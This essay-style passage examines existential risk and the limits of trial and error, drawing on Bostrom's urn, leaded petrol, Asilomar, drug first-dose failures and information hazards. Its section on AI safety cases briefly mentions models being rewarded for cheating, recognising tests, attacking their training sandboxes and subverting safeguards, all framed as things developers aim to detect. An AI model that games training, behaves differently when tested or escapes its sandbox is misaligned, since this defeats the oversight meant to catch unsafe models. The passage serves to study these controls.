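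In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far by luck rather than careful policy.

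He illustrated this with an imagined history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Suppose instead that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard might try to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government might close the physics departments, but the expelled students would try to guess the reason. Once the method got out, somebody would use it, and soon few people would dare to live in a city.

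Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every country to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

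This threshold is far below extinction, so trial and error fails for a different reason than the one he gave in 2002. After the first few explosions in the easy-bomb story, billions of people would still be alive and would know exactly what had gone wrong. But correcting it would be very hard, because they could not remove the knowledge from the world or collect every piece of glass.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation isn't doomed. Somebody could invent an affordable defence that closes a vulnerability, and governments could strengthen policing and international cooperation before the dangerous invention arrives.

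### Extinction, permanent damage and late discovery

Writers on this subject often say that people "cannot learn" from a certain error, but they may mean quite different things by it.

Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. A regime that took permanent control of the world would have much the same effect, since the people who understood the mistake would have no power to correct it. Trial and error cannot correct either catastrophe once it has happened, so the remaining questions are how likely such a catastrophe is and whether smaller failures would give enough warning.

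Permanent damage is a weaker objection. Every death is irreversible, yet doctors learned from the deaths of heart patients and used what they learned to save others. A lesson keeps its value as long as there is something similar left to protect. Hunters who wipe out one species of seabird can spare the next, but people have only one climate and one ozone layer, so they could use a lesson only to protect whatever remained of them. Häfele made the related point that ecosystems may take longer to recover than any human society has experience of.

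Damage can also appear too late, after people have repeated the mistake for years, as it did with leaded petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and filling stations began to sell it in 1923. Several workers who made the compound died in 1924. Sellers suspended sales while a government committee examined garage workers and drivers. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it recommended further study because longer exposure might do harm that a short investigation would miss.

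The worry about leaded petrol was justified. The harm was hard to detect because a child who loses a few IQ points does not look ill, and by mid-century there were few unexposed children for comparison. It took until 1979 for Herbert Needleman and his colleagues to publish their finding that schoolchildren with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. By then the United States had begun to reduce the lead in petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

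Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or caught fire. The chemicals were safe in the home, but in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly. In 2022, United Nations assessors expected Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

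Delayed harm is especially dangerous while the use of a product is growing. If use doubles every five years and the harm takes twenty years to appear, people will be using sixteen times as much when they see the first effects. Most of the damage from their past use will not yet have appeared.

Even so, people eventually corrected both mistakes, and Bostrom himself classed the thinning of the ozone layer as global but endurable. An error discovered late usually does more harm but can still be corrected. Defenders of trial and error can fairly cite these cases as successes, although people did more than wait for visible harm. Molina and Rowland warned of the danger eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Some luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with them, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought that if manufacturers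 had happened to build their products around bromine, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before anyone was prepared.

Late discovery could be more serious when several causes combine. The chapter *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that existential outcomes may come from interactions between social and natural processes, many of which would not look like a global threat on their own. Such a disaster might have no obvious first trial to forbid.

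### What the critics say

Many critics object that an argument of this kind can forbid almost anything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action, because either may do terrible harm. For example, a large asteroid could end civilisation, which is a strong reason to learn how to deflect one. But Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it. Building the technology and refusing to build it could both lead to extinction, and Jonas's rule cannot settle the choice until somebody estimates which outcome is more likely. His exception for averting a supreme evil does not help, since both sides can claim it.

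An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) compares concern about existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal punishment gives people a reason to believe in God however much they doubt it. The essayist also denies that people are powerful enough to annihilate humanity, or too weak to recover from mistakes made in the normal advance of science. IEET has also published the related complaint that Bostrom treats risk as a threat when it is also an opportunity. The comparison with Pascal is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a bare possibility as decisive, but it is weaker against someone who describes a mechanism and gives it a probability of several per cent. The confidence in recovery rests on past disasters that people survived, but nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone.

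The argument also relies on scenarios that nobody has verified. Weinberg had noticed that unlikely reactor failures, once discussed publicly, came to seem more plausible than the experts who first raised them had intended. Bostrom's 2002 paper has a similar weakness. It listed possible sudden causes of extinction in rough order of probability, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, ahead of both badly programmed superintelligence and engineered disease. Eighteen years later, Ord's *The Precipice* put unaligned AI first, with about a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe within a century. Bostrom had offered his order only as a basis for discussion, and he was right that people have to act on their best current estimates. But when good thinkers' estimates change this much, a policy that depends on the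 exact figures will be fragile.

A third objection is that a civilisation that stopped inventing would remain exposed to asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural plagues until one of them destroyed it. This is true over long enough periods, but it is a weak reason to hurry. Ord estimated the total natural risk of extinction at about one in 10,000 per century, so a pause of a few decades would add very little risk. Wildavsky made the stronger argument that people die of curable diseases while they wait for the cure.

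### Would faster invention be safer?

In a 2022 reply to Bostrom, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok used the urn to argue against him. He pointed out that one ball can change the colour of another. A cheap engineered virus is much less dangerous to people who already have cheap vaccines and good masks. If every black ball has such an antidote somewhere in the urn, people are safer when they draw many balls at once. In an urn of ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote, drawing one ball at a time gives a 50% chance of getting the antidote first, while drawing five at a time gives a 72% chance of getting it first or in the same handful. Tabarrok says faster drawing also helps because it shortens the time between a dangerous invention and its remedy.

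Other readers answered that discovering a protection does not put it in place. A murderer needs to release a virus only once and in one place, while a vaccine has to reach people nearly everywhere before it protects them, so discovering both on the same day would not make anyone safe. Tabarrok replied that by an antidote he meant something cheap and powerful enough to cancel the danger if both arrived together. His conclusion follows from that definition, but nobody knows whether such an antidote exists for every danger. Nuclear weapons still have none, more than eighty years after the first test.

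Tabarrok also objects to the remedy that Bostrom discusses. Bostrom holds that civilisation would need real-time surveillance of the whole world to gain a general ability to stop black balls that let individuals kill millions. Tabarrok thinks that a world government with such powers would itself be an existential danger. Governments have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history, and rulers who wanted to stay in power would have reasons to crush dissent, block useful inventions and seek dangerous weapons for themselves. If such a government turned out badly, nobody outside it would be strong enough to end it, so the remedy could also be a mistake that cannot be corrected.

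Defenders of Bostrom answered that he analyses surveillance rather than simply recommending it, and that its value depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Some also thought a temporary increase in surveillance might be enough, but Tabarrok replied that governments rarely give back such powers. His objection applies strongly to a worldwide surveillance state but much less to narrower precautions. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Governments could reverse that policy if it turned out to be a mistake.

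## The case for exploring in stages and within limits

People who work with dangerous things usually start with a trial too small to do serious harm. They still learn by trial and error, but they move to a larger trial only if the results so far justify it. Supporters of this approach can accept Bostrom's point that some errors would be final, and they hope to find a fault while its effects are still small enough to survive.

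### How staging works

Suppose a company has a new pesticide and wants farmers to use it on 1,000 fields in one valley. It starts with ten fields, because it could compensate ten farmers if the pesticide ruined their soil. Before spraying, it writes down what will count as a pass, say healthy soil in all ten fields after a year. It does this early because people who have spent years on a product are good at finding reasons to dismiss a bad result. It also names a result that would end the trial at once, such as traces in a drinking well, and gives somebody the authority to end it. It chooses a chemical that breaks down within weeks and keeps the old pesticide in stock, so that farmers can switch back if the trial fails.

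If the pesticide ruins one field in five, spraying all 1,000 fields in the valley at once would ruin about 200. A trial on ten fields would ruin two on average and has an 89% chance of ruining at least one, which would stop the project. If all ten survived, a second stage of 100 fields would almost certainly reveal the fault and would ruin about 20. On average, the staged plan would ruin about four fields.

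### The Asilomar conference

In the summer of 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, lectured in Sicily on joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that about eighty people then discussed the hazards of genetic engineering until midnight. One worry was that the hybrid DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and spread a cause of cancer. Berg postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*.

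On 26 July 1974, Berg and other biologists published a letter asking colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The pause was voluntary, and scientists seem to have kept to it.

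In February 1975 scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists met at Asilomar, California, to decide how the work could resume. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. *CRISPR as agent* records four levels of physical containment, ranging from little more than good laboratory practice to airlocks and sealed cabinets. The participants also wanted biological barriers, meaning host bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. They advised against some experiments because no containment then available seemed good enough.

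Nobody had measured these risks. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that the participants expected their first estimates to be intuitive and wanted scientists to re-examine the levels as they learned more. But learning more seemed to require the experiments people feared. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could find out the truth "without taking a minimum of risk".

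Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) partly solved this problem by experimenting in a high-containment laboratory. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. If bacteria could spread a tumour virus, these mice should have caught it. In 1979 the researchers reported that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than as an ordinary virus. In 1976 NIH had issued strict rules for the researchers it funded. It began to relax them in 1979, and within a few years had exempted most routine experiments.

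Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can start with strict limits and loosen them as they learn. It is weaker evidence that containment works, because the organisms turned out to be fairly harmless, so the barriers rarely had anything dangerous to hold back.

### First doses in humans

Drug developers follow a more established version of the same scheme. They first test a compound on cells and animals. Then they give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers (phase 1), then to perhaps a few hundred patients (phase 2), and finally to hundreds or thousands (phase 3). Regulators and ethics committees can refuse permission along the way.

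In 2006 the scheme failed at the first human dose. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It binds to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. T cells normally need two signals to activate, as *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains, but TGN1412 could activate them without the first.

*TGN1412* describes how the developers chose the dose. Monkeys had received 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each week for four weeks without apparent harm. The developers treated this as the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), converted it to a human equivalent and added a safety margin. *Beyond Body Weight* notes that the first human dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, was 500 times lower than the monkeys' dose.

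On 13 March 2006 doctors in London gave this dose to six healthy men, starting the infusions only about ten minutes apart. Within about an hour and a half the men had headaches, back pain and fever, and then their organs began to fail. They were suffering a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of signalling molecules, causing inflammation that damages the body. All six survived after intensive care, but one man lost parts of his fingers and toes, and *Living in LALA land* reports that some of the men suffered permanent injury.

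The developers had based their large safety margin on a monkey species that reacts differently from humans. Certain memory T cells carry the CD28 receptor in humans but largely lack it in that species. Later calculations suggested that the dose, which had seemed tiny, occupied about 90% of the available receptors.

Under a 2007 European Medicines Agency guideline, developers of high-risk drugs now also estimate the "minimum anticipated biological effect level" (MABEL), the lowest dose likely to have any effect in a person, largely from tests on human cells. They treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the others. *Immunocytokines in cancer* (2026) recommends MABEL as the main basis for first doses of powerful immune drugs, because their effects can rise very steeply with the dose. TGN1412's original developers had based the 2006 dose on tests in an unsuitable animal. Researchers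 later gave the drug to new volunteers, starting at about a thousandth of that dose and increasing it gradually, and saw no cytokine storm.

A trial in Rennes, France, went wrong in 2016 although its doctors had raised the dose gradually from one group of volunteers to the next. One man in the group taking 50 milligrams a day went to hospital on a Sunday evening, and the next morning staff gave the other five another dose. The man died about a week after he was admitted. Small dose increases were not enough in this trial because staff did not stop dosing to find out why the first man was ill. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* reports that the agency revised its guideline again after the trial.

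### Choices that people can correct

Doctors running a drug trial know who has taken the drug and can stop giving it, but nobody has that kind of control over a technology on which millions of people already depend. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, in his words, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Much of the world's motoring, for example, depended on leaded petrol by the time investigators had enough evidence for a ban.

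Collingridge recommended choices that people can correct later. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost" and wanted it to be low. A power company that builds small plants one at a time can change its plans after the fifth, while a company that has spent ten years and most of its money on one giant plant will probably finish it. Collingridge criticised nuclear power, the space shuttle and large irrigation schemes for their long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. One drawback of his advice is that small units lose economies of scale. Genus and Stirling also object that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence.

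The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, asks when it is acceptable to try a new technology on society. He calls a technology experimental if people have had little experience of using it. Introducing it is then a social experiment, even if nobody intends it as one. Medical researchers ask each subject for informed consent, but the makers of a new reactor cannot identify everyone it might harm. If they could, one person's refusal would block the benefits for everyone else, and some of the information that people would need does not exist yet. Van de Poel therefore returns to the principles behind medical ethics and derives sixteen conditions from them:

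| Principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor risks while respecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks as far as is reasonable; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; settle who is responsible for what |
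| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people affected; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; give those affected influence; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; keep harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it |

The condition about resilience comes from Wildavsky, and the one about deliberate scaling from Popper. Van de Poel allows a strong enough moral reason to override any of the conditions, so they are not a checklist. That seems sensible for ordinary technologies, but it gives little guidance when a valuable trial fails one condition badly. For example, people cannot withdraw from an experiment with something that spreads through the air, and no one can compensate those it kills. *Editors' Overview* also reports the philosopher Kroes's argument that "control"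 loses its usual scientific meaning when the experiment is on society.

### Thresholds and safety cases for AI

AI developers base many of their stages on what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have them. In these policies, a company typically names a dangerous capability in advance, tests for it and promises specific safeguards if a model has it.

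OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to such harm more dangerous, for example by helping people with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

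A review at release would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face. Two months after the attack, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed an earlier check, requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to the nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers justify building a system as well as deploying it.

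Much of the proposal fits the general scheme. Developers would check that training tasks do not reward cheating. They would also use versions of the model from partway through the run to attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models train. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should measure whether a model recognises tests and set levels at which this would block progress. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the proposal, says that several senior managers would review the case and each could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers would also track where they had used a misaligned model, for instance to produce training data for another, so that they could undo its effects.

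OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. The guidelines also cover only this kind of training, not deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the full plan would be far better than existing practice but was unsure it would be enough.

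In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its own safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to examine claims about matters such as whether training had rewarded models for subverting their safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that evaluators did not get the same access as employees, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The assessors can publish criticism, but the company still decides whether to train, whereas drug regulators can refuse permission for a trial.

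### When small trials miss the danger

In the pesticide example, ten fields were enough because the fault appeared in individual fields. Suppose instead that the pesticide kills bees. If the company treats ten fields, the valley's bees mostly feed elsewhere and the crops do well, but if it treats 1,000, the bees die out and so do the crops that need them. The company could run the small trial properly, see it succeed, and still learn nothing about this danger.

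Some faults also take time to appear. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, looked safe in animals and in short human trials. In 1993 doctors gave it to 15 patients for longer, and after some weeks several developed liver failure. *Beyond Body Weight* records five deaths and two liver transplants. It explains that the drug damaged human mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, through a transporter that the test animals lacked. The doctors stopped the drug when they saw the harm, but some patients kept getting worse.

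Defenders of staging can reply that developers should extend trials to cover whatever dangers might arise. A longer trial can reveal slow poisoning, tests on human cells can reveal harms that tests on monkeys miss, and treating one isolated valley can reveal the effect on bees. Limited internal use of OpenAI's long-running model also revealed faults that earlier tests had missed. But developers have to suspect a danger before they can design a stage to detect it, so staging reduces the need for foresight without removing it. This is especially troubling for AI if a stronger model behaves differently from the weaker ones that passed.

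### When people loosen the criteria

A company that has already paid for nine stages will be reluctant to declare the tenth a failure. Collingridge thought competition made this worse, since firms come to compete over one technology and stop considering alternatives. According to *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*, arguments about containment after Asilomar shifted from whether the rules were proportionate to whether they were affordable or convenient.

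AI companies face less outside pressure to keep their criteria. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to announce any change and check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause. Companies sometimes tighten their rules too. After the Hugging Face attack, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework and had held back its largest planned training run.

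Changing a criterion is sometimes justified. NIH had good reason to relax its rules, because years of experiments and a direct test on mice had made the danger look smaller. A company that relaxes a rule because a rival is ahead has learned nothing new about the danger. One remedy is to have someone other than the experimenter decide whether the evidence justifies a change, which is the role drug regulators play.

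OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. OpenAI would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reports that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Common thresholds would reduce the pressure to cheat only if companies could check that their rivals followed them.

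### When there is no safe first step

Staging assumes that a small first trial is possible. A smaller dose usually does less harm, but a small sample of living microbes can grow into a large one. If an organism can multiply and spread, one escape may be enough to do severe harm, and the size of the original experiment hardly matters. Mirror-image bacteria, which nobody has built, are a current example of this concern.

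Researchers can sometimes study such a danger without creating it. The polyoma experiment used a virus that threatened mice instead of people, and used weakened bacteria as a further safeguard in case a cabinet leaked. Engineers can test components, and biologists can work with fragments of an organism when those fragments cannot reproduce. These substitutes help as long as the dangerous property does not depend on the complete system. Häfele objected to testing reactors in pieces because some of their dangers do depend on it.

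If researchers cannot find a safe and informative substitute for a dangerous experiment, the staged approach does not justify starting it. Supporters of the approach then have to agree with Häfele that trial and error is unacceptable for that experiment, at least until someone finds a smaller one that addresses the same question.

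## The case for holding back knowledge, and the hazards of studying existential risk

Researchers can run a dangerous experiment without an accident and still cause harm by publishing the result. Barriers and small first steps guard against things that escape from a trial, but researchers want to share what they find, and their careers depend on publishing it. If the result is true and useful, someone who wants to hurt people may be able to use it too, and nobody can recall it the way a drug maker recalls a faulty drug. So some people who accept careful experiments still want to keep certain findings private, or not look for them at all.

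Physicists faced this choice before the atomic bomb existed. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, whose own measurements had misled them about graphite, turned to heavy water, which was much harder to get. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them down. Two years later Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed from this silence that physicists there were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. The letter may not have mattered much, because Stalin's spies had already reported on the British work.

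### Four kinds of information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He leaves out false information, such as a claim that a poisonous medicine is safe, because its harm is mostly obvious. He classifies the hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads, and four of his types matter most for research.

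A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, while an idea hazard can come from a general idea alone. The thought that fission might power a bomb was enough to set capable physicists to work, and after Hiroshima governments knew that such a bomb was possible.

An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. A person who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a report that ranks a country's worst weaknesses saves him the work of searching through them. The better the defenders rank the weaknesses, the more useful their list is to him. In a template hazard, people copy a whole way of behaving without anyone describing it to them. For example, a student who joins a laboratory whose director skips the safety checks will probably learn to skip them too.

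Secrecy works better against some of these hazards than others. A laboratory can lock up a data file, but it can't stop other people from having the same idea. An attempt to hide something may also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

He also gives a reason to hold back research itself, not just its publication. Suppose a country can keep its weapons secret only until they are about one generation ahead of its rivals'. If it invents new generations faster, its lead stays the same and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. A country that could be confident of staying ahead in fission bombs might therefore have been unwise to hurry towards the hydrogen bomb. But governments rarely have that confidence. The Soviet Union tested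 a thermonuclear device less than a year after the first American test.

Bostrom listed ways knowledge can do harm, but he did not try to estimate how often it does or weigh the harm against the benefits.

### Thinking first and acting later

Bostrom thought that research on existential risk might do more harm than good, although he preferred to believe that it helps on balance. The research looks harmless because most of it consists of reading and writing, but someone who has a good idea about how civilisation might end will want to share it.

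In 2019 Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing for Convergence, an organisation that studies strategy for reducing existential risk, argued that it was nevertheless safer to start by thinking than by acting. In their scheme, values research is about what to aim for. Strategy research is about how best to reach a broad goal, for instance how to divide money between the risks from AI and from engineered diseases. Tactics research is about how to carry out one part of the plan, such as building trust between the American and Chinese governments. They thought people in the field roughly agreed on the goal but did not know which actions would help, which would achieve nothing and which would make matters worse.

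People usually learn a lot by acting, but if they don't know which actions help, they may try one that backfires in a way that is hard to reverse. For example, campaigners who approach ministers badly may make a government less willing to take existential risk seriously. This possible damage reduces the net value of what they learn.

In an invented example, a campaign has a 40% chance of gaining 10, a 30% chance of changing nothing and a 30% chance of losing 20. Its direct expected value is 4 − 6 = −2. If the lessons are worth 5 to later campaigns, the net value is 3. If a study of past campaigns produced lessons worth 4 and put nothing at risk, it would be the better choice.

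Rozendal and colleagues added that strategy research gives general advice, which is further from action and leaves more chances to catch a mistake. They expected progress at each level of research to begin slowly, speed up and then level off, so they advised researchers to work at the highest level where new information would still change the answer, rather than all doing strategy research forever. They also accepted that people may have to act on their best guess if a catastrophe could come soon or someone else is about to take a step that is hard to reverse.

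A commenter named Max doubted the desk study would be worth anything like 4. He agreed that such research had produced some valuable insights, for example that human-made existential risks are much larger than natural ones. But he thought research cut off from practice had already yielded most of what it could, and he could point to few valuable results from the previous five years. He expected more from gathering data, or from interviewing American officials to learn what they understood about AI.

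Max also pointed out that some contact with practice is quite safe, since people can work in a government or interview its staff without recommending anything. Rozendal agreed, and said that the article should have warned against "affecting" or "changing" the environment instead of interacting with it. This much narrower argument is still a good reason to delay a large campaign, but not to stay away from practice, and it is compatible with the small, reversible trials that Popper and Lindblom recommended.

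The article also acknowledges that strategy research can do harm. A researcher who maps the ways humanity might destroy itself may find a new one, and publishing it could inspire malicious or careless people. Poor research can confuse decision-makers. If it exaggerates how little anyone knows, careful people may hold back while careless ones go ahead. In the discussion that followed, one reader concluded that public strategy research probably does net harm, because good work can create information hazards and bad work confuses people. Another answered with counterexamples, including the paper that described the unilateralist's curse. So far people have only offered examples, and harmful ones would be hard to collect because terrorists seldom record which articles they read.

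### Warnings that inspire

Al-Qaeda left such a record on two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul late in 2001, after the Taliban had lost the city. According to the seller, they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. They contained a message to Atif about chemical and biological weapons, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes al-Zawahiri as writing that, despite the extreme danger of the weapons, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had repeatedly worried in public about how easily people could make them. He and Atif began a small programme the following month.

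Some analysts think he meant William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the people in Washington. This is a guess, since the message doesn't name anyone.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) goes further, citing a 2002 magazine article for the claim that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. The message itself supports a weaker claim. The warnings probably steered people who already wanted to kill on a large scale towards one kind of weapon. Al-Zawahiri had no obvious reason to mislead Atif about where the interest came from, but al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction. In 1998 bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty, and Harmouch (2026) traces the group's work on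 them to a long-standing ambition. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought that al-Qaeda became interested after the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center dates the growth of the chemical and biological work to the group's move to Afghanistan in 1996, before Cohen's broadcast.

This fits Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard, but part of what attracted al-Zawahiri was the false belief that these weapons were easy to make. His programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and letters from the first scientist he hired show that the man failed to get the materials he needed. A more accurate account of the difficulty might have discouraged the project, or at least made it less attractive.

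Some people have also exaggerated how far the programme got. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, says that al-Zawahiri started in 2001, copied methods from scientific journals and began to grow anthrax. In the 1999 message, he only lists articles he wants someone to obtain. An American commission did report in 2005, from secret sources, that al-Qaeda had got further than analysts once thought, but it also questioned how reliable those sources were.

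Lewis and colleagues mention an older case, in which Japanese officials inferred that biological weapons must be useful because Western powers had renounced them in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Japan went on to develop and use them. Few people would conclude that governments should not have signed the treaty, so a warning can be worth giving even if it has a bad effect.

### Weighing who gains

Lewis and colleagues argue that security rules for biologists deal mainly with materials, although information is increasingly the greater danger. Officials can list the organisms that need a licence, but they cannot make a similar list of facts, because the same knowledge of a virus may help one person make a vaccine and another plan an attack. It therefore matters a good deal who is likely to use that knowledge.

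Publishing simpler facts adds little risk if the likely attackers are few and expert, because they probably know those facts already. But if the attackers are many and unskilled, even a fact that an expert could easily rediscover may give them a step they couldn't manage alone. The risk also depends on how much a finding adds to what is already public. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to give away.

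Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack that would do harm H, and publishing a finding would double that chance but also let defenders prepare. Without publication, the expected harm is 0.01H. With publication, it is 0.02H multiplied by the share of the harm that defenders fail to prevent. On these figures, publication is worthwhile only if defenders can prevent more than half the harm. If publication tripled the chance of an attack, they would have to prevent more than two-thirds. People who argue over a particular paper often disagree about how much publication would raise the chance of an attack and how much harm defenders could prevent, and nobody can measure either well.

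The size of H also matters when the estimates are uncertain. An experiment on mousepox raised the fear that a published finding might help someone defeat the smallpox vaccine. Lewis and colleagues would demand much stronger reasons for publishing such a finding than for publishing one that might give terrorists a new poison. They also want researchers to consider the hazard before they begin, because once a result exists, a public quarrel over whether to publish it will draw attention to it, and bad actors may learn from it which approach the experts fear most.

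### Two organisations that kept their research private

AI safety researchers worry that an insight meant to make AI systems safer may also help rivals make them more powerful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was one of the first organisations to act on this concern. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, as saying that most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. This reversed the normal academic practice of sharing results unless there is a reason to withhold them.

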